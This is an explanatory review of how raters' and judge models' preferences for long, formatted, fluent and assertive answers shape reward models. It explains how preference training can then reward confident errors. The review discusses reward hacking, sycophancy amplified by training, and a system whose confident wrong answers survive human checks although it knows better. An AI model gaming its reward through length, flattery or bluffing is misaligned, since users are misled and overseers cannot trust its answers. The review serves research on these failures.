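# Rater Preferences for Confidence, Length and Fluency as Incentives Against Accuracy

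## How approval becomes a training signal, and when it works against accuracy

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train partly on approval. People compare an assistant's answers and pick the ones they prefer, or another model chooses in their place. Developers then adjust the assistant's model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. They also use similar comparisons to rank competing models.

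A rater (a person who compares or scores model answers) can approve of a false answer, because raters usually have no answer key. But they can always see how long an answer is, how tidy its layout is, how well it reads and how sure it sounds. If those features influence their choices strongly enough, a model gets more approval for a confident guess than for an honest "I don't know", and training on approval then pushes it towards guessing.

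### From raters to a trained model

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text from the internet and other sources, is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops. Both outputs contain the right answer but present it differently, and Lambert describes the preference stage of training as largely a matter of style.

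The standard recipe for that further training has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Third, the assistant wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the assistant could drift from its imitation-trained starting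 point.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. "Preference training" covers these and related methods. Developers usually repeat the training, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the comparisons and the reward models as they go.

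InstructGPT's training comparisons came from about 40 contractors. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one contractor's label. The team put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Even so, on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Training on approval can therefore make a model more accurate, even though it can also create an incentive against accuracy.

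Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use judge models, which are language models that compare or score other models' answers. They supply comparisons for training and rank assistants on public leaderboards. They scale well, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may pass on their own biases. For questions with a checkable answer, developers also use automatic graders, which run tests on a program or compare the answer with a key. These graders mark most benchmarks and now supply rewards for a separate stage of training, which Lambert lists alongside preference training.

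### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which they do by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all comparisons. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

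The formula has no term for truth. Correctness will raise r if raters tend to choose correct answers, and length will raise it too if they also tend to choose long ones. r combines both effects in a single number.

Suppose, for example, that correctness adds 2 to r and each extra 100 words adds 0.5. A short correct answer competes with a wrong one of varying length.

| Extra words in the wrong answer | r(wrong) − r(correct) | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
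|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 200 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 500 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 800 | +2.0 | 88% |

When two answers are the same length, this judge picks the correct one seven times out of eight. If the wrong answer is 400 words longer, the two are equally likely to win, and if it is 500 words longer, it wins about 62% of the time.

### What counts as a bias towards a surface cue

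A surface cue is a feature of an answer, such as length, formatting or tone, that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. A judge has a surface-cue bias if changing the cue changes its approval when correctness stays the same. For a reward model r, the size of the bias is the average of r(y′) − r(y) over pairs of equally correct answers y and y′ that differ in the cue.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test reward models for length bias. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. Some of the models they tested favored length, and others penalized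 it.

A bias in this sense is a measurement and need not be a fault. Three cases need separating:

- **Honest evidence.** The cue carries real information about quality, and a sensible judge uses it.
- **Harmless taste.** The cue decides between answers that are equally correct. Some people like bullet points.
- **Outweighing.** The cue lifts a wrong answer above a correct one, or a confident guess above an honest admission of ignorance.

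A preference for confidence, length or fluency is an incentive against accuracy only when it outweighs accuracy in the judge's choice. The same judge's preference can be harmless on one pair of answers and outweigh accuracy on the next. In the invented example, the dividing line is 400 words.

Expressions of doubt show why the list needs a separate entry for honest evidence. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model competent at the task should score a plain correct answer at least as high as a correct answer with a hedge (a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but"), followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong answer. A judge that followed this order would be biased under the definition, because it would respond to the hedge even when correctness was fixed. It would still behave well, because a hedge can lower the score of a correct answer but raises the score of a wrong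 one. Problems arise when a judge marks hedges down on both correct and wrong answers.

Length bias is harder to identify. Suppose someone asks whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 in Python. One answer is "No." Another is "No" followed by an explanation that Python stores these numbers in binary, where they have no exact form, and advice to compare them with a small tolerance. Both verdicts are correct. Nearly everyone would prefer the second answer, which is many times longer, but it is not obvious whether that preference is length bias.

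A rater who prefers an explained answer to a bare "No" is not necessarily rewarding length, because the explanation also changes what the user learns. A cleaner test would add a version of "No" padded with filler to the same length. The rater is responding to length if the filler raises approval as much as the explanation does, and to content if only the explanation raises it. Length and content are hard to separate outside a laboratory. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. Rating scales do not always separate the two either. In the instructions behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, the top verbosity score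 covers both repetition and insightful detail, and a wrong answer can still count as succinct.

One line of work splits a judge's preference into a part that does not depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer holds. According to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. This only partly justifies the preference for length, because information is measured statistically, as conditional entropy, and an invented explanation can contain as much of it as a true one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat length as a mixed feature, which contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness but is also associated with hedging and with flattery of the user. They add that comparisons alone cannot fully show which of these a rater was responding to. The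 Python answer therefore belongs under honest evidence as long as its explanation is true, or the rater can tell when it is not. A judge that gives the same credit to a fabricated explanation falls under the third case.

### When approval tracks truth, and how training breaks the link

The gap between approval and truth hardly matters when the judge can check the answer. Whether code passes its tests or a proof passes a proof checker doesn't depend on tone. If such a grader rewards wrong answers, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), would call that a specification failure for the developer to fix. Human checking is a weaker guarantee and may weaken further. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example of misalignment in which a system's confident answers survive human scrutiny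 even though the system in some sense knows they are wrong. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens.

The other situation is that the cue correlates with the truth and continues to do so once training starts. The second condition is harder to meet, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on it. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal across the behaviour of some starting policy (for a language model, the answers it gives before optimisation). Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a decent stand-in for short commutes under ordinary human driving, but it can stop being one when a controller sets out to maximise speed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*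 (2022) reports reward hacking even in simulated environments where proxy and true reward remained clearly positively correlated.

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. With the usual penalty on drift from the original model, the best achievable model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward score and β measures how hard the developers optimise. In the example of the invented judge, the wrong answer with 500 extra words scores 0.5 higher than the short correct one. If the model at first gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time, the wrong answer's share rises to 29% at β = 1, 75% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 10, even though the judge preferred it only 62% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey,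 notes more generally that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in this step.

The example leaves out an important option, a long correct answer, which would score 4.5, more than either of the other two. Under this scoring, a model that can produce such an answer gains nothing by being wrong. The scoring works against accuracy when the model cannot produce an answer that is both long and correct, especially when it lacks the correct answer. Then it can raise its score only through length and assurance. This is consistent with a result from Shapira and colleagues. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or lacks, the change that training produces is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's frequency before training. If the model almost always answers a question the same way, p is close to 0 or 1 and training changes the behaviour little.

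Their own subject is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each of a set of prompts containing a mistake, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher, and it makes the model more truthful when that answer is the correction.

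*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model before its score stops tracking raters' preferences. Because human labels cost too much, a large "gold" reward model stood in for the raters, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As optimisation against a small model continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one above). Simple independent noise in the small model could not explain the fall, because with such noise the gold score should keep rising, only more slowly than the small model's score.

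More comparisons increase the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting model. The distance a model can safely move from its starting point therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

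Both sets of experiments concern the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. The gold model stands in for raters, and neither set uses an answer key. There is a further gap between raters' judgments and the truth, which more comparisons from the same raters will not close. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the bias towards agreement remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted reward model, because it comes from the raters' choices.

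### Judges' tastes and marking rules

A benchmark's scoring rule can also reward guessing, whatever judges prefer. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention such as "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none. This is true even if the grader is a program that makes no marking errors and ignores length and tone.

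Unlike a rule of this kind, raters' preferences can also favor hedging. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved.

Judges' preference for long, confident answers and a scoring rule that gives "I don't know" zero need different fixes. Correcting the preference still leaves the model with a reason to guess. Deducting points for errors makes guessing riskier, but judges can penalise only the errors they recognise, and a rater without an answer key will miss some that are fluently written.

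## The preference for long and formatted answers

When people compare two answers to the same question, they choose the longer one somewhat more often. Reward models trained on those choices often favour length more strongly than the people did, and models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on what the extra words contain, and many of the studies cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the added content.

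### People

The early evidence consists of simple counts. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choices in several preference datasets. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The table adds a count from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* for HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

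| Dataset | Who chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to open questions) | Raters | Longer answer chosen in 55.7% of pairs |
| HH (test pairs) | Raters | Longer answer chosen in 58% of pairs |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Site users, by upvotes | Longer answer chosen in 59.6% of pairs |
| LMSYS Arena (open chat) | Users | Chosen answers average 192 words, rejected ones 160 |
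| AlpacaEval (instructions) | GPT-4 | Chosen answers average 325 words, rejected ones 239 |

Some datasets show little or no preference for longer answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in length between the answers its human and AI judges preferred and the ones they rejected. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%.

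*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) examined how the preference for longer answers changes with the difference in length. It compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three native speakers and GPT-4 judging each of 21,690 pairs of answers. Both the human raters and GPT-4 slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew as the gap widened, but weakened beyond 100 words. When the gap was 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and the human raters were slightly more biased. The researchers had capped answers at 300 words, and suspect that the very long ones often contained gibberish because models write these languages less well. If so, raters favoured length less when the extra text was visibly bad.

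In the same data, when the raters found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 still preferred one of them in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for the raters. Correctness cannot have had much influence on most of those choices, so length and other surface cues may have affected them.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reaches a similar result with tighter controls, though on data from late 2023. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the analysis could compare answers to the same prompt while adjusting for the model, the display order and eleven other features of the text. Of all the features, length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) scored 5.56 points higher, compared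 with 3.69 points for a similar increase in relevance to the prompt. The 5.56-point difference is modest next to the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers to a prompt. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, the link with length was weaker, at 1.84 points.

PRISM's participants also tended to describe longer answers as more "factual and informative". The survey combined both qualities in a single item, so it is unclear whether length made answers seem more factual or only more informative.

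### Reward models

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH and used it to score 4,000 language model outputs. The scores rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounder, a factor related to both an answer's content and the rater's verdict on it. A reward model can then use length as a shortcut and still do well on test pairs, because the same shortcut works there. The scores alone don't establish this, since the longer outputs may have been better.

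For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from one model and measured the correlation between length and reward. The correlation averaged 0.72 for a reward model trained on WebGPT, 0.55 for one trained on Stack Exchange and 0.67 for one trained on RLCD, a dataset of automatically generated preferences. WebGPT's raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the scores of the reward model trained on their choices closely tracked length.

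To find out why, the team tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. On most pairs it stayed near zero, which suggests the model had trouble learning what the raters wanted. Length is easier to learn from the data than quality, and where the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer. This preference also accounted for most of its confident mistakes.

The team then removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each size of gap. On WebGPT the correlation vanished, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than a coin toss. The Stack Exchange model also lost its correlation but kept an accuracy of 61.9%, so it had learned something besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved. (Singhal and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning against these reward models, which a later section covers.)

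Later work found the same weakness in reward models built on newer language models. In *Bias Fitting*, a standard reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the raters on 80.7% of the HH pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 56.9% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. For a reward model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is worse than chance. Reward rose with length in an almost straight line up to about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), then flattened and in some cases dipped.

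More recent reward models still tend to give longer answers higher rewards. Fein and colleagues report correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.37 on RewardBench 2, a standard test set, including for models that developers had trained to have no length bias. These are rank correlations across a benchmark, so comparing them with the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported does not show how much reward models have improved.

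Replacing a general impression of quality with a checklist does not necessarily remove the preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a training setup in which 90.2% of the checklist's weight went to items requiring something to be present. Longer answers satisfied more of those items because they had more chances to include what was required, but they did no better on items requiring something to be absent.

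### Judge models

With judge models, the most informative early experiments come from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. Their work spells out the split mentioned earlier, in which the quality a judge sees in an answer is roughly the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the chance that the judge accepts the answer regardless of its length. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

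To test this, the team had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions in several styles and judge the results against its own ordinary answers. Repeating the same answer three times, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Ten public reward models ranked these three styles in the same order, with average scores of 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16.

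Human raters judged some of the same comparisons. The team also repeated the comparisons with reference answers about as long as the answer under test.

| Style of answer | Ordinary reference: raters | Ordinary reference: GPT-4 | Length-matched: raters | Length-matched: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

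Matching for length roughly halved both the advantage of detailed answers and the disadvantage of concise ones among human raters. These raters penalized concise answers more than GPT-4 did, which fits the result from *PARIKSHA* and counts against the idea that length biases only machine judges. However, GPT-4 wrote the matched references to a word limit, which may have changed more than their length.

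The last row of the table comes from a prompt for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 15.5% to 29.9%. The prompt didn't add to GPT-3.5's knowledge, although it may have brought more of that knowledge into the answers.

### Lists, bold type and emoji

Formatting is easier to study, because a researcher can remove it and leave the words alone. Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers for each of several features, stripped out the feature, and asked GPT-4 Turbo and a range of reward models to choose between the two versions. A judge with no taste for formatting would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, with lists 75.8%, with emoji 86.8% and with links 87.3%. (A link may also add information, since it can point to a source.)

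The reward models' preferences were less uniform. One, FsfairX, chose bold type 95.5% of the time but emoji only 15%. Another, ArmoRM, chose bold type 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists. Human voters in LMSYS Arena also tended to choose answers with more bold type and lists, but less strongly than GPT-4, and they did not share its preference for emoji and links.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

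Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a comparable test on newer judges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then collected verdicts from people, four reward models and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They report that the models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. The preference for structure is less worrying, because people liked the structured versions about as much as the reward models did. In the reward models' training data, the structured answer had won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer had structure. The judge models disagreed much more with the human majority on length.

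Human raters in PRISM showed the same preference. Chen and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings was associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, about a third of the figure for length.

A preference for lists may be harmless, since lists can make an answer easier to read. But Zhang and colleagues found cases in which bold type led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content. Training with format preferences may also make models somewhat less truthful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that reducing these preferences made the trained models more truthful on a standard test in three of four settings.

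### Do people simply want more detail?

Much of the preference for length may be reasonable. When Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback in PRISM, they found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. The search missed many indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ratings. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study, participants tended to scan long answers for what they needed but still said they valued them.

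Short answers can also leave out things that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how models answer when they believe that the user likes brevity. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro cut its median from 530 words to 152, and its share fell from 96% to 89%. Both models dropped a larger share of optional points than of critical ones, and most of the loss came from the shortening itself. A judge who marked down every long answer would therefore reward answers that omit critical points.

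Other evidence suggests that longer answers are not always more useful. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students understood more after a tutor's reply with concrete elaboration, even after adjusting for length. Longer replies were associated with less understanding and more renewed confusion, but students with harder problems may have received longer replies, so this does not prove that length was the cause. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. This is closer to evidence of surface cues outweighing accuracy, though it does not show that length was the cause.

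Most of the evidence for length bias cannot show whether raters prefer length itself, because longer answers in ordinary data also tend to contain more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case. It used answers generated to differ in quality, and in 99.3% of the pairs the better answer was also the longer one. Always choosing the longer answer would have been more accurate than the human raters, who picked the better answer 66.9% of the time. In a follow-up, the same raters compared the excellent answer with a newly generated, longer one. The paper acknowledges that even this does not isolate length, because the new answer may contain more useful analysis.

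Dataset counts and reward–length correlations have the same limitation, and comparing answers to the same prompt, as in PRISM, only partly removes it. Rewriting answers is better, but it can also add information. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The "verbose" version also mentions jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a stress hormone, so a judge could prefer it for its content.

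The clearest tests of length add words without adding content. Hu and colleagues repeated the answer, and Fein and colleagues used the padding test described earlier. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a subtler version for judge models, which adds a few explanatory or transitional phrases while keeping the facts and logic fixed. The preference for length is much less consistent in these tests. GPT-4 gave lower scores to answers with repetition, and some of Fein and colleagues' reward models preferred the padded answers while others preferred the unpadded ones.

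Information therefore explains much of the preference better than word count does, at least in judge models. GPT-4 also marked down answers that Hu and colleagues had deliberately made illogical or self-contradictory, even though these contained about as much information as the ordinary ones. But a judge can detect those faults from the text alone, which it can't do with a plausible invented detail.

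## Fluent and assertive wording as a substitute for correctness

A rater who can't tell a true detail from an invented one can still judge a text by its wording. Fluency is how easy a text is to read, which depends on clean grammar, familiar words and a sensible order. Assertiveness is how much certainty a text conveys. A writer can add it with a strengthener such as "I am certain that", or by stating a claim without qualification.

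An answer can be assertive without being fluent, as in "treaty tordesillas 1494 no question", or fluent without being assertive, as in "Spain and Portugal probably signed the treaty in 1494, though I would check the date".

Calibrated confidence differs from fluency and assertiveness because it is a property of a set of answers, not of a single one. Suppose a model states 100 dates without hedging. That wording is justified if 97 of them are right and too strong if only 60 are, but each answer reads the same in either case. A rater who sees one answer can therefore tell how assertive it is, but not how well calibrated the model is.

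### Why ease and certainty persuade

Psychologists studied the effects of fluency and assertiveness long before chatbots existed. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that people take the ease of processing a statement, known as processing fluency, as a sign that it is true.

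The effect is small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) put it at 0.13 standard deviations in the colour experiment, compared with 0.49 for repeating a statement in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. They also trained people to associate ease with falsehood, and found that the usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. Polished prose differs from both repetition and colour, so these experiments support the mechanism but don't show how strongly it affects ratings of chatbots.

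Relying on ease is sometimes reasonable. If most of what people read is true, a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true than one that doesn't. Good prose can also be a sign of a careful author. But a language model can write equally polished sentences around a right date and a wrong one, so readers can't use the polish to judge whether the date is right.

Assertiveness has a corresponding effect called the confidence heuristic, in which people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. According to MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people without other information assume that confident speakers are more likely to be right, but drop this assumption when they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

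The British Psychological Society describes an experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) in which participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible, so the error did more damage to the witness who had been sure of it.

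This would discourage bluffing if raters regularly learned which answers were wrong. In the experiment, participants learned about the errors and knew which witness had made them. A rater comparing two model answers rarely gets such feedback, and may not know which model wrote either answer or how often that model has been right. If the heuristic works the same way for chatbots, assertive wording should gain the most approval on questions that raters cannot check, and could lose approval where they catch the error.

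### What annotators miss in assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the most direct test on model answers. It first examines what goes into an overall rating, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote some of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

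The team then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting material in the user's request) also lowered it, but much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of texts.

Factual errors may have had a low weight because people didn't notice them, rather than because people care little about facts. The regression relied on error marks from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a standard index of agreement). Noisy marks would make factual errors look less important than they were.

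The annotators' error marks also reflected their general impressions of an answer. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer and let it influence how they judge each kind of error.

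In the second experiment, they varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Another pair of instructions asked for simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 answers from five models. Crowdworkers again marked the errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding those the crowdworkers marked as refusals.

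| Hidden instruction | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers whatever the tone, and the gap was widest for authoritative answers. They reported errors in those answers at about 9% of the researchers' rate, compared with 57% for cautious answers. Ranking the first three rows by accuracy using the crowdworkers' marks would reverse the correct order, putting the authoritative answers first and the cautious ones last. The same reversal appears for inconsistency, which crowdworkers found in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of authoritative ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%, respectively.

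Complex language did not hide errors the way an assured tone did. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

The sample behind the researchers' column is small. If they divided the 300 answers evenly, each row has about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. That is weak evidence that authoritative answers really contained more errors than ordinary ones. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

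A larger problem is that the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. With the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B replied under the cautious instruction that it didn't know much about sloe gin, and outlined how to make regular gin. Under the authoritative instruction, it gave a recipe with quantities. The paper's checks adjust for how many errors each set of answers contained but not for how hard they were to find, and a wrong quantity in a recipe may be easier to miss than a mistake in a vague paragraph.

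Assertive answers also received higher overall scores. A third group of annotators rated assertiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to establish which causes which, since better answers may simply seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes this harder, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers are often persuasive. Some models also reached a given quality score with less assertiveness than others. Command 52B needed the least, so an answer can score well without being especially assertive.

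### Fluent errors and the people who use them

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone but did not control which errors the models made. *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), an experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, varied fluency and accuracy independently, using four chatbots: fluent and accurate, fluent and hallucinating, curt and accurate, and curt and hallucinating. According to Radboud's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

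Compared with the curt, hallucinating chatbot, one of the tied systems adds fluency and the other adds accuracy, so the tie means that fluency raised ratings by as much as accuracy did. How worrying that is depends on how much accuracy mattered to these users. If they couldn't recognise the errors, accuracy would have added almost nothing to the ratings, and fluency would have needed to add almost nothing to match it. If they recognised the errors, fluency made up for a fault they could see.

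In a related experiment, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, which then gave them false information. McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants could click a button to check the information, and those who did became more sceptical, while a small warning icon alone made no difference. Every answer was false, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational style also makes true answers more believable.

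In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read models' answers to questions, some right and some wrong, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated this when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is what one would expect if they were responding to presentation. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that conveys certainty can therefore help readers, provided that it reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

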